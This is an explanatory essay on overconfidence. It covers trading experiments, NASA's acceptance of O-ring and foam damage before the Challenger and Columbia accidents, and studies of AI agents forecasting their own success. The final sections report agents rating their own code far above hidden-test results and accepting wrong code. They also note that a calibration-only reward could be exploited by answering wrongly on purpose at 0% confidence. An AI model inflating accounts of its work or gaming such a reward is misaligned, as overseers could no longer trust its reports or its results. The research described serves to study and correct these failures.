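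Among equally knowledgeable students, the more confident ones made less use of a hint sheet that would have improved their play. They also bet slightly more, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

In the second study, Stone and colleagues tried to change students' confidence without changing their knowledge. They showed some of the 115 students how far their confidence had exceeded their accuracy on an earlier test. The others got a graph of card odds that looked helpful but was hard to use. Average confidence fell from 78% to 72% in the first group and rose only from 78% to 79% in the second. Neither group's knowledge changed significantly.

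The more confident group then bet an average of $67.02 a hand, compared with $57.21 in the less confident group, and consulted the hints less. This is weak evidence that confidence causes risk-taking. The difference in bets was significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test, which counts only effects in the predicted direction. In a two-sided test, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance would be about 8%. Nearly all of the change in confidence came from lowering it, so the study is better evidence that feedback makes people more cautious than that extra confidence makes them reckless.

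Neither study examined where unjustified confidence comes from. Stone and colleagues describe an experiment in which Phillips and Landon gave some blackjack players a winning streak and others a losing one. The winners bet more afterwards and were less willing to take useful advice. Phillips and Landon didn't measure confidence, and the winners may have bet more simply because they felt freer with money they had just won. Together, though, the experiments suggest how a run of luck could lead people to take more risk while making them less likely to look for information that would correct them.

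### Does experience cure it?

Gervais and Odean's model predicts that overconfidence grows after success but eventually fades with experience. Deaves, Lüders and Schröder tested this in *The Dynamics of Overconfidence* (2005) with a monthly survey of stock market forecasters. The forecasters gave ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the DAX, Germany's main share index, six months later. Such ranges measure overprecision more directly than bold forecasts do. The published version (2010) reports that forecasters as a group were extremely overconfident and became more so after success. But the more experienced forecasters were more overconfident than the less experienced ones.

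A strong enough bias would produce that result, as it does for the trader who counts each success twice. Selection could also produce it. If employers dismiss forecasters after a bad run, many of those with long careers will have been lucky early on and drawn the wrong conclusion. Chen and Jiang also found that analysts weighted information better early in their careers, but they attribute this to incentives, since an early mistake damages a reputation more.

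The same survey found that overconfidence across the market as a whole rose after high returns. In *Investor Psychology and Security Market Under- and Overreactions*, Daniel, Hirshleifer and Subrahmanyam use self-attribution to explain why rising prices tend to keep rising for a while. Investors become much more confident when good news follows their purchase of a share, but bad news lowers their confidence less. Their growing confidence pushes the share price too high, and the price later falls back.

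There is less evidence that overconfident chief executives are better than average. In *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020) compared detailed assessments of executives with a common sign of overconfidence, holding on to stock options when it would be wiser to cash them in. Chief executives who did this had lower general ability on average. This doesn't refute the model, because people can be overconfident for reasons other than past success, and everyone in the study was already successful enough to run a company. But it does mean an observer can't assume that an overconfident executive has earned part of that confidence.

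Managers also differ from traders because they can influence the results they predict. strategy+business' *How a CEO's High-Octane Optimism Can Fuel Success* describes work by Hilary, Hsu and Segal in which managers who became optimistic after good performance set higher goals and achieved them. A manager who expects record profits may work harder to produce them, so a forecast that was too high when she made it can still come true.

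## The Space Shuttle and the lessons drawn from near misses

Traders lose money often enough that a mildly biased trader can correct his opinion of himself. People who run a system that fails disastrously once in 100 attempts may wait years for a failure that corrects theirs. NASA's Space Shuttle flew 24 times before Challenger broke apart in January 1986, and 87 more times before Columbia did in February 2003. Each accident killed all seven crew members. NASA knew that the part that caused each accident had been malfunctioning for years. Each safe landing after such a malfunction was a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but by luck did not. NASA mostly treated these near misses as evidence that the Shuttle could withstand the malfunctions, rather than as warnings.

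### The O-rings before Challenger

The Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were made of stacked steel cases. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between the cases. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch either ring. In its 1986 report, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how NASA and the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, came to accept that hot gas was reaching the rings.

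The first sign of trouble came in 1977, before the Shuttle had flown. Thiokol had calculated that pressure would close the joint at ignition, but a test showed that it opened the joint and loosened the rings' grip. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would matter much. But Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was in charge of the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He then drafted two memos, which his branch chief signed. The first warned of catastrophic failure, and the Commission found no reply to either.

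Once the Shuttle was flying, inspectors examined the boosters after each mission. These were the main steps towards accepting the damage:

| Flight | What inspectors found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | First erosion of a primary ring, 0.053 inches deep | Nobody raised it at the readiness review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion of two primary rings | NASA accepted that erosion might recur |
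| January 1985 | Soot beyond several primary rings and, for the first time, heat damage to a secondary ring | Thiokol called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint that had never sealed, eroded by 0.171 inches, and a secondary ring eroded by 0.032 | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, and its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived it for every later flight |

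In 1984, NASA relied on a calculation that O-ring erosion could go no deeper than 0.090 inches and a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. This left a margin of about 5%. The damage in April 1985 was nearly twice the calculated maximum. Managers explained that the calculation applied only to rings that sealed, and that an inadequate leak check had missed a bad one. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that the result should have made him doubt the same analysis for the joints between the cases.

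NASA tried to fix the problem by running the leak check at a higher pressure. But the check could blow holes in the putty that protected the rings, and the holes let through jets of hot gas. As the pressure used on the nozzle joints rose from 50 to 100 to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damaged nozzle seals rose from 12% to 56% to 88%. NASA and Thiokol knew the check could contribute to the erosion, but they wanted to be sure each ring could seal.

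NASA had formally raised its rating of the danger during this time. In December 1982, Marshall accepted that the secondary ring might not work once the joint had opened, so it reclassified the joint as one whose failure could destroy the vehicle. NASA's rules required a backup for such a part, but officials waived the rule in March 1983. Many managers still believed that the secondary ring would work in all but the worst cases. The official who approved the waiver later recalled that the boosters had seemed one of the least worrying parts of the Shuttle.

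### The night before the launch

The flight of January 1985 had been the coldest so far, with the O-rings at 53°F. Thiokol then tested how well a compressed ring stayed in contact with the metal as the metal moved away. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. In July, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers in writing that a leak could kill a crew. In October, his colleague Robert Ebeling wrote a report on the lack of progress that began "HELP!"

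On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted a freezing night in Florida, and Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F. The Presidential Commission recounts that George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that the data did not change the case for flying. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers reversed the recommendation, and Challenger launched the next morning with its joints at about 31°F.

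Lund later told the Commission that Thiokol usually had to prove it was ready to fly, but that night it had tried to prove the motor would fail, which nobody could do. Boisjoly admitted he could not put a number on his concern, and another booster had leaked soot at 75°F.

The evidence was stronger than it seemed on the call. The participants had compared temperatures only for flights on which the rings between the cases were damaged. Those temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. When the Presidential Commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. The engineers had named cold as the danger before the launch, which makes it less likely that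 the pattern was a coincidence found by searching old data. Avalanche researchers similarly lack a comparison when they study only trips that ended in accidents.

### The foam before Columbia

The Shuttle's external fuel tank was insulated with foam, and the original design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the craft. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) records that debris nonetheless damaged Columbia on the Shuttle's first flight, in 1981, and engineers had to replace more than 300 heat-resistant tiles. NASA had images of 79 missions, and they showed foam coming off on 65.

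Some of the largest pieces of foam came from a ramp on the tank, near the struts that held the orbiter, which carried the crew. NASA first saw foam come off this ramp in 1983 and opened a formal anomaly, which it had to resolve before the next flight. It closed the anomaly after repairing the orbiter, but the paperwork did not mention fixing the foam. After a similar loss in 1992, one office called the damage an accepted risk, while another said that foam loss was not a safety issue. NASA increasingly treated foam damage as a maintenance job between flights.

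A much closer call came in 1988, when debris from a booster's nose cap hit the orbiter Atlantis. The crew inspected the damage in orbit with a camera on the robotic arm, and the commander said the orbiter looked as if someone had blasted it with a shotgun. After landing, engineers counted 707 marks and found a missing tile. The tile happened to have covered a thick aluminium plate, and the heat of re-entry might have burned through if the plate had not been there. NASA changed the material on the nose cap and considered the matter closed.

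In October 2002, a piece of ramp foam hit a booster and left a dent about four inches wide and three inches deep. This time, managers did not formally classify the strike as an anomaly. They asked for an investigation but let its deadline slip until after the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's last. They justified continuing to fly by arguing that foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights and that the workers who applied it each had more than 20 years' experience. The Board pointed out that the workers' experience did not make another loss of foam less likely.

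Most of the 112 flights were also weak evidence about what a large piece of ramp foam would do to an orbiter, because as far as NASA knew, the ramp had shed foam only four times. If each such piece had a 10% chance of destroying the orbiter, there would still be a 66% chance that none of the four did.

NASA's safety office also estimated a 99% chance that the ramp area would not shed foam. It had left out the early losses, included a second ramp that had never shed foam, and ignored the many flights without usable pictures. The Board counted seven losses in the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10%, including the loss on Columbia's last flight.

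After Columbia's launch in January 2003, engineers saw on film that foam had struck the orbiter, and they asked for pictures of it in space. Managers cancelled one request and asked the engineers to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures, which was difficult without having them. The left wing, which the foam had damaged, failed on re-entry.

### How deviations became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of the Challenger accident in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She attributed the accident to the normalisation of deviance, which *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* describes as a gradual redefinition of the anomalous as normal. Engineers see something that the design should not allow, analyse it and conclude that the system can tolerate it. Their decision sets a precedent, so when the problem recurs, they treat it as a known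 condition. When it gets worse, they extend the range of what they consider known.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same sequence in the O-ring and foam decisions. Vaughan largely wrote that chapter of the Board's report, so it does not independently support her account. But the documents that the two investigations quote do show NASA relaxing its standards as the damage recurred.

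Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, described in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report, how officials took damage as reassurance. Erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the ring to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, because its beams were not supposed to crack at all. Nobody understood why the erosion varied, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next flight.

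He found a similar loosening of standards for the Shuttle's main engines, which worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. The original rule allowed an engine to run for only half as long as two test engines had run without failure. After some turbine blades cracked at 1,375 seconds, NASA made that the limit for blades, even though some recent tests had found cracks at 1,150 seconds. NASA then argued that a crack did not count as a failure unless the blade broke. The same process had occurred in a part that hadn't caused an accident. This matters because investigators normally examine the history of whatever failed, and so may mistake ordinary decisions for fatal ones.

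Feynman compared the decisions to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot gives little reassurance about the second. The Board objected that someone playing Russian roulette knows he may die, while NASA's staff thought each launch was safe. Feynman might well have agreed, since he also wrote that officials had fooled themselves. If they had, the accidents happened at least partly because people misjudged the danger, not simply because they knowingly accepted more of it.

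### What 24 safe flights can show

Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates of risk and management the lower ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The Shuttle's record before Challenger could hardly distinguish between these estimates. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is

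0.99²⁴ = 79% if the risk is 1 in 100

0.99999²⁴ = 99.98% if the risk is 1 in 100,000

The record therefore favoured management's estimate by a factor of only about 1.3 (99.98 / 79). Someone who had thought the two estimates equally likely should still have given the engineers' figure a 44% chance after 24 safe flights. It would have taken about 300 safe flights to favour management's figure by 20 to 1. A single loss is 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' figure as under management's.

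NASA could have learned more about the risk without losing a shuttle. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 past flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that these rockets had carried no crew, and that the chance of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman questioned whether they meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it should be.

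A system with a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster would rarely have near misses, so repeated damage to the O-rings, which were critical seals, should have made the engineers' higher estimate of the risk more plausible. NASA treated the safe landings as evidence of safety and gave too little weight to the damage.

### How people respond to near misses

Experiments suggest that this mistake is common. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked people to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a forecast dust storm. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged were more willing to drive, although everyone had the same estimate of the chance of damage. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses made the same probability feel less dangerous.

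Such a reaction isn't always irrational. Suppose an expert puts the chance of damage at 40% per storm and the rover survives three storms undamaged. If the expert were right, that would happen only 22% of the time, so a sensible driver might begin to doubt the estimate. Such doubt is much harder to justify when the stated risk is 1 in 100, because a short run of successes is then likely even if the estimate is correct.

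In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. They used scenarios about hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen took it as a sign of resilience, so they underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions. Making it clear that a disaster had almost happened countered this effect because people then saw the near miss as a sign of vulnerability.

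The O-rings' performance on the cold flight of January 1985 could be interpreted in two ways. Managers said the joints had held, while Boisjoly said hot gas had got past the primary rings. The experiments with hypothetical storms show that interpretation can change people's choices, but they can't show how much it mattered at NASA, where managers also had a launch schedule to keep.

### Rare events and hot stoves

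People who learn about risks from experience tend to give rare events too little weight, even without any near misses. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues offered people a choice between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the people who read a description of the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had to learn the odds by sampling the two options.

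Participants typically drew only about 15 samples in total. Someone who draws seven times from the risky option has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss, and many people therefore chose the gamble without having seen it. But small samples can't be the whole explanation. In *Small Feedback-Based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-Based Decisions*, Barron and Erev (2003) had people choose repeatedly between two unlabelled buttons and see the result each time. These people still underweighted rare outcomes after many rounds, perhaps because they relied mainly on the most recent results.

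Unlike these participants, NASA's managers had both experience and written warnings. The experiments therefore apply better to a manager who had seen only safe landings than to one who had read the memos and dismissed them.

Experience can also make people too cautious. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), Denrell and March used mathematical models to study this effect. They called it the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will not sit on a cold one either. Someone who has a good result early on continues and gets more information, but someone who has a bad result may give up the activity and never learn that it was bad luck.

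People who face the same risk can underestimate or overestimate it, depending on their luck. Suppose 1,000 operators each plan 24 flights with a 1% chance of disaster on each. About 786 will see no disaster, and many of them may conclude that the risk is close to zero. The other 214 or so will see at least one, which suggests a risk of 4% or more, and if they stop flying they will never learn that this estimate is too high. A later survey of the operators still flying will therefore reach mostly the lucky ones. People with long experience of a dangerous activity may fear it too little partly because those who became frightened have quit.

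### Skill, pressure and hierarchy

Challenger is a poor example of skill leading to overconfidence, because some of the people who knew most about the O-rings were the most worried about them. The Presidential Commission found that the managers who made the final decision did not know about the recent O-ring problems or Thiokol's original advice, and probably would not have launched if they had. It also noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

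NASA's managers may not have believed their own estimate of 1 in 100,000. Feynman suspected that the agency exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability, whether for its own staff or for outsiders. An analyst who issues a bold forecast to attract clients may likewise not believe it.

Pressure and hierarchy are only part of the explanation. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of Vaughan's book, says that she looked beyond schedule pressure to how knowledge was scattered across the organisation and how unwelcome test results were habitually explained away. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* lists production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture in her explanation.

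Engineers had the habit too. Thiokol's engineers played down the joint's movement when Marshall's engineers first objected to it, and as late as 1984 they did not agree that a design change was essential. Even Boisjoly was comfortable with flying at ordinary temperatures, because he expected the rings to seal in the first fraction of a second. Engineers also disagreed about how likely the main engines were to fail. Those at the manufacturer put the chance at 1 in 10,000, those at Marshall at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100.

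Success with similar equipment probably added to NASA's and Thiokol's confidence. Thiokol had based its joint on that of the Titan, a very reliable military rocket, and NASA cited the Titan's record as a reason to keep the design. But the Shuttle's O-ring was meant to take the full pressure of the hot gas, unlike the Titan's. Skiers make a similar mistake when they trust a familiar slope after the snow has changed.

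The foam is a better example of misplaced confidence among experts. Engineers had written increasingly worried memos about the O-rings, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no similar series about foam. Both engineers and managers had come to see foam strikes as routine. After the strike on Columbia, managers relied heavily on an expert on the orbiter's tiles who did not think the foam was a danger. But the front edge of the wing was made of reinforced carbon panels, and he lacked the expertise to judge damage to those.

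## AI agents predicting their own success

Overconfidence is easier to study in AI agents than in NASA's managers, whose beliefs investigators of the Shuttle accidents had to work out from memos and testimony. Researchers can ask an agent how likely it is to succeed, let it try, and repeat this on hundreds of tasks. Most of this research uses programming tasks, because automated tests can check whether the code works. If some correct code fails the tests, the agent will look more overconfident than it is.

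### Forecasts before a single task

For *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut ran three experiments on language models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The newest were OpenAI's GPT 5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025. The first experiment used 1,140 short Python problems. The researchers asked each model for the probability that it would solve each problem in one attempt, and warned that failing after a confident forecast would be a very serious mistake. Separately, they had the models attempt the problems.

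Some of these models can reason at length before they answer. Barkan and colleagues turned this off so that a model couldn't solve the problem before giving its forecast. The results therefore describe those models without the reasoning they would normally use on hard problems.

Every model overestimated how many problems it would solve. Most were better than chance at predicting which problems they would fail, but more capable models weren't generally better at it. Among the Claude models, though, overconfidence shrank with each step up in general ability, and predictions of which problems they would fail seemed to improve. Even so, most Claude models were worse at predicting their failures than several of the GPT and Llama models.

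### Contracts that pay or cost a dollar

A bad forecast does harm only when someone acts on it. In the second experiment, each model played a contractor offered nine programming contracts, one at a time. It could accept or decline each one. If it accepted, it earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code. The model could see the earlier contracts and the results of those it had accepted.

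Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them. On average, a model would break even by accepting every contract or by declining them all, and would earn $4.50 with perfect foresight. Each model went through 512 sequences, which covered every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks.

GPT 4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or decisions over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more selective. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half, which is the ideal share, and its profit rose. Other Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also earned much more with experience. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, so more capable models were not always better at learning from failure.

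The successful models gained mainly by declining more contracts, not by getting better at predicting which ones they could complete. This works for any agent whose forecasts are better than chance. Suppose an agent can complete 50 of 100 contracts, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. If it accepts them all, it makes nothing. If it declines the 50 it thinks it is least likely to complete, 30 of which it would have failed, it completes 30 of the remaining 50, fails 20 and makes $10.

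On average, every model still forecast a success rate above 50% on the ninth contract. Sonnet 3.5 could nonetheless accept the right share because it was averse to risk. Barkan and colleagues found that each model accepted a contract when its forecast was above a fairly consistent threshold. From the thresholds, they worked out how much each model seemed to value money. A rational agent with *w* dollars is indifferent to a contract when

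*p* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*)

where *p* is the threshold and *u*(*w*) is the value the agent places on having *w* dollars. Suppose an agent with no money accepts only contracts for which its forecast is above 70%. If *u*(0) is 0 and *u*(1) is 1, then *u*(−1) must be −2.3, so losing a dollar matters 2.3 times as much as gaining one. If the agent's forecasts are also 20 percentage points too high, it will accept contracts exactly when its real chance is above 50%, which maximises its profit. Its caution happens to cancel out its overconfidence.

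The models' choices were roughly rational given their forecasts, so their bad choices came mainly from forecasts that were too high. The result also suggests that the models acted on the forecasts they stated, rather than stating one number and acting on another. Most models were about equally averse to risk whether or not they had made money, but they were less averse once they had lost more than $2.

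Barkan and colleagues instructed the models to treat a failed contract as a sign of overconfidence, so the better ones may have been following that instruction rather than drawing the lesson themselves. They also selected the tasks by outcome, mostly ones that every model had solved or every model had failed. This could exaggerate overconfidence, as with the physicians who received unusually hard cases, but it can't explain the results of the first experiment, which used the whole set of problems.

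### Forecasts during long tasks

A model might judge its chances better once it has started a task and seen its difficulties. In the third experiment, ten models tried to fix reported bugs in real software projects, on 499 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On each task, a model could use its tools up to 70 times, for example to read a file or run code, and it gave a new probability of success after each use. This time, some of the models could reason before answering.

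Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became substantially less overconfident as it worked. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete, which improved their discrimination at first. It then rose slowly on the other tasks too, and their discrimination fell below its starting point. Most OpenAI models discriminated slightly better as they worked. Reasoning models did no better than the others, which surprised the researchers.

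*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from late 2025 on harder tasks, 100 of them drawn at random from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The average solution in that benchmark changes 107 lines of code across about four files. One copy of a model attempted each task, and another copy estimated the chance that the attempt would succeed. The second copy gave its estimate before the work, at three points during it, or afterwards, when it could read the finished code but not run it. In one version of the review afterwards, it had to search the code for bugs before giving its estimate.

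| Model | Tasks completed | Forecast before | Forecast after | Forecast after searching for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The forecasts were so inflated that predicting each model's average success rate every time would have been more accurate. A common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where success counts as 1, failure counts as 0, and lower scores are better. Someone who knew GPT's average success rate and forecast 35% every time would have scored 0.23, while GPT's best score was 0.31. The other two models also scored worse than constant forecasts of their own success rates would have.

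For all three models, forecasts made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews made after it, even though the forecaster had less information. Claude's AUROC was 0.64 before the work and 0.55 after. But the 95% confidence intervals, 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67, overlap heavily, and both include 0.5, the score expected from chance. Gemini completed only 22 of the 100 tasks, which left few successes to compare with failures. The study is large enough to show that these models were overconfident, but too small to show when their forecasts are most informative.

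Kaddour and colleagues suspect that finished code reassures a reviewer because it looks plausible. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success because the exact name of the setting would be hard to find without outside documentation. After reading the code, it gave 82%, but the code failed.

Agents' confidence fell partway through a task. Claude's average forecast dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its real success rate. Confidence fell about as much on successful attempts as on failed ones, so the drop did little to identify the attempts that were going wrong. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on the successful ones. Gemini's forecasts seemed to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones better later in the task, though their AUROC reached only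 0.64.

This fall seems to conflict with the rising confidence of the Sonnet models in the earlier study, but the two studies used different tasks, models and forecasters. Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a second copy and told it to consider whether the first showed signs of confusion.

### Telling the reviewer to look for bugs

Telling reviewers to search for bugs lowered their average forecasts by 12 to 15 percentage points. In one task, a one-line change was supposed to make a library website show an extra identifier, but it failed. An ordinary reviewer had given the change an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to search for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%. The instruction resembles asking a physician to consider an alternative diagnosis.

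However, a lower forecast isn't necessarily better informed. When most attempts fail, taking 12 points off every forecast improves calibration even if nobody reads the code. GPT's forecasts seem to have improved this way, since they fell by 12 points on failed attempts and 11 on successful ones. Kaddour and colleagues achieved much better calibration by applying a statistical correction to GPT's ordinary forecasts.

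Gemini's forecasts fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. These reviewers may have found real faults, but the differences could be due to chance. The search also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

The models were usually wrong even when they agreed. Before the work began, all three made the same prediction about success or failure on 87% of the tasks, but Kaddour and colleagues counted only 13% of those shared predictions as correct. When the models searched for bugs as reviewers, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those.

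### Models released in 2026

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models that anyone can download, with two small models. Each estimated its chance of success before starting a task on a computer's command line. The researchers then gave it 32 attempts at the task. The results for a set of 100 tasks were:

| Model | Success rate | Average forecast | Overestimation |
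|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 13 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 22 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 38 points |

The strongest model was the least overconfident, but largely because the models' forecasts differed much less than their results. The Dunning–Kruger effect in people probably has partly the same cause. On one task from a second, harder set, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. All three models lowered their forecasts on the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell.

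In a preliminary study reported in *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents rebuilt computer programs from scratch and then scored their own work from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, and GPT-5.5 gave themselves scores that were on average about 20 points higher than their results on hidden tests. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently rated itself too highly, and gave scores in the mid-90s to several programs that scored below 50 on the tests.

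Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, is the clearest exception to the general pattern. It usually rated itself too low, typically by more than 10 points, but it averaged nearly 97% on these tasks, so it had almost no room to overestimate itself. People also tend to underestimate their scores on easy quizzes. On one program where Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did badly, each gave itself about 70, while the true scores were 7 and 14.5.

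These agents aren't optimistic about everything. In the main study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 how long a task would take them. The agents mostly overestimated the time, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take.

None of these studies asked GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, both from September 2026, to estimate its chance of completing a task. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested whether these two models and eight others could tell if finished code was correct. Each model reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, some its own and the rest written by the other models. Half of the pieces were wrong. The models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

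Seven of the models, including Opus 5.5, accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The three OpenAI models accepted less of it, but they also rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code, and they weren't much better at telling good code from bad.

Cuadron and Gupta also studied what happens when an agent doesn't notice its mistakes. They gave agents chains of 20 programming requests, each starting from the code left by the previous one, and never told them whether their work had passed the hidden tests. The agents completed between 66% and 84% of the requests, depending on the model, but on average only about half of the chains ended with all the code working. Requests that started from faulty code failed about twice as often as those that started from sound code.

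The agents wrote and ran their own tests, but work that passed them was barely less likely to contain a hidden mistake. Telling the agents only that an outside check had failed helped more. When they were told this and had a chance to make repairs before the next request, they fixed 28% to 60% of newly failing tests. Without the message, they fixed 8% to 30% while working on the next request.

### Does capability bring overconfidence?

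These studies provide good evidence that AI agents are overconfident, but not that more capable agents are more overconfident or that skill causes overconfidence. Nearly every model tested was overconfident on programming and other computer tasks. GLM-5.2 is the only leading 2026 model tested on forecasts made before starting a task.

If anything, the evidence points against the second claim. Among the Claude models that Barkan and colleagues tested, the more capable ones were less overconfident. GLM-5.2 was also less overconfident than the two small models. The Llama and GPT models showed no trend. Opus 5 was less confident than Opus 4.8, though this comparison uses different runs of a preliminary study.

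These comparisons also gave weak and strong models the same tasks, which left the strong ones less room to overestimate themselves. In practice, people tend to give a better agent harder work, so a new model could be less overconfident than its predecessor on any given task but just as overconfident on the tasks it receives. That would match Moore and Healy's finding that people overestimate themselves most when a task is unexpectedly hard.

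None of these studies can test whether skill causes overconfidence. The models differ in size, age, training data and developer, so any trend across them could have many causes. A better test would compare one model's forecasts on the same tasks at several stages of its training, adjusting for its success rate at each stage. Even then, training might increase both its skill and its confidence without either affecting the other.

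### What training rewards

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and behaviour that earns a reward becomes more likely. When a computer can check the answer, a common scheme gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that this encourages a model to guess when it is uncertain.

If a guess has a probability *p* of being right, it earns *p* points on average, while admitting uncertainty earns nothing. Guessing therefore pays even when *p* is 1%. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, guessing pays only when *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) is above zero, which means

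*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, as in the contract experiment, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. A penalty of 9 points raises that threshold to 90%.

This could explain why a model attempts tasks that it will probably fail, but not why it forecasts an 80% chance of success. A student should guess on an exam that has no penalty for wrong answers, but she can still admit that she is guessing. Forecasts may be inflated partly because the reward doesn't depend on them. If a model has learned to sound confident, this kind of training doesn't correct the habit.

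Training may also make models more overconfident. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that this kind of reinforcement learning improves reasoning but makes models excessively confident in wrong answers. This may be because a model that has learned to repeat whatever earned a reward can settle on a single answer, even when that answer is wrong. The reasoning models in the study by Barkan and colleagues were no better at forecasting than the others, which fits this explanation, but the evidence is weak because those models also differed in other ways.

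### Rewarding accurate forecasts

One remedy is to make part of the reward depend on the forecast. Suppose an agent states a probability *c*, and the outcome *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It could earn 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², which is 1 minus the Brier score for that task. If its real chance of success is *p*, its average reward is

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)²

The last term is zero only when *c* equals *p*, so an accurate forecast has the highest average score. An agent with a 60% chance of success would average 0.76 points if it forecast 60% and 0.67 if it forecast 90%.

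On its own, this reward is easy to exploit, because an agent could earn the full point every time by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) warns that training on calibration alone may reduce accuracy, and works out which reward schemes encourage both accuracy and calibration.

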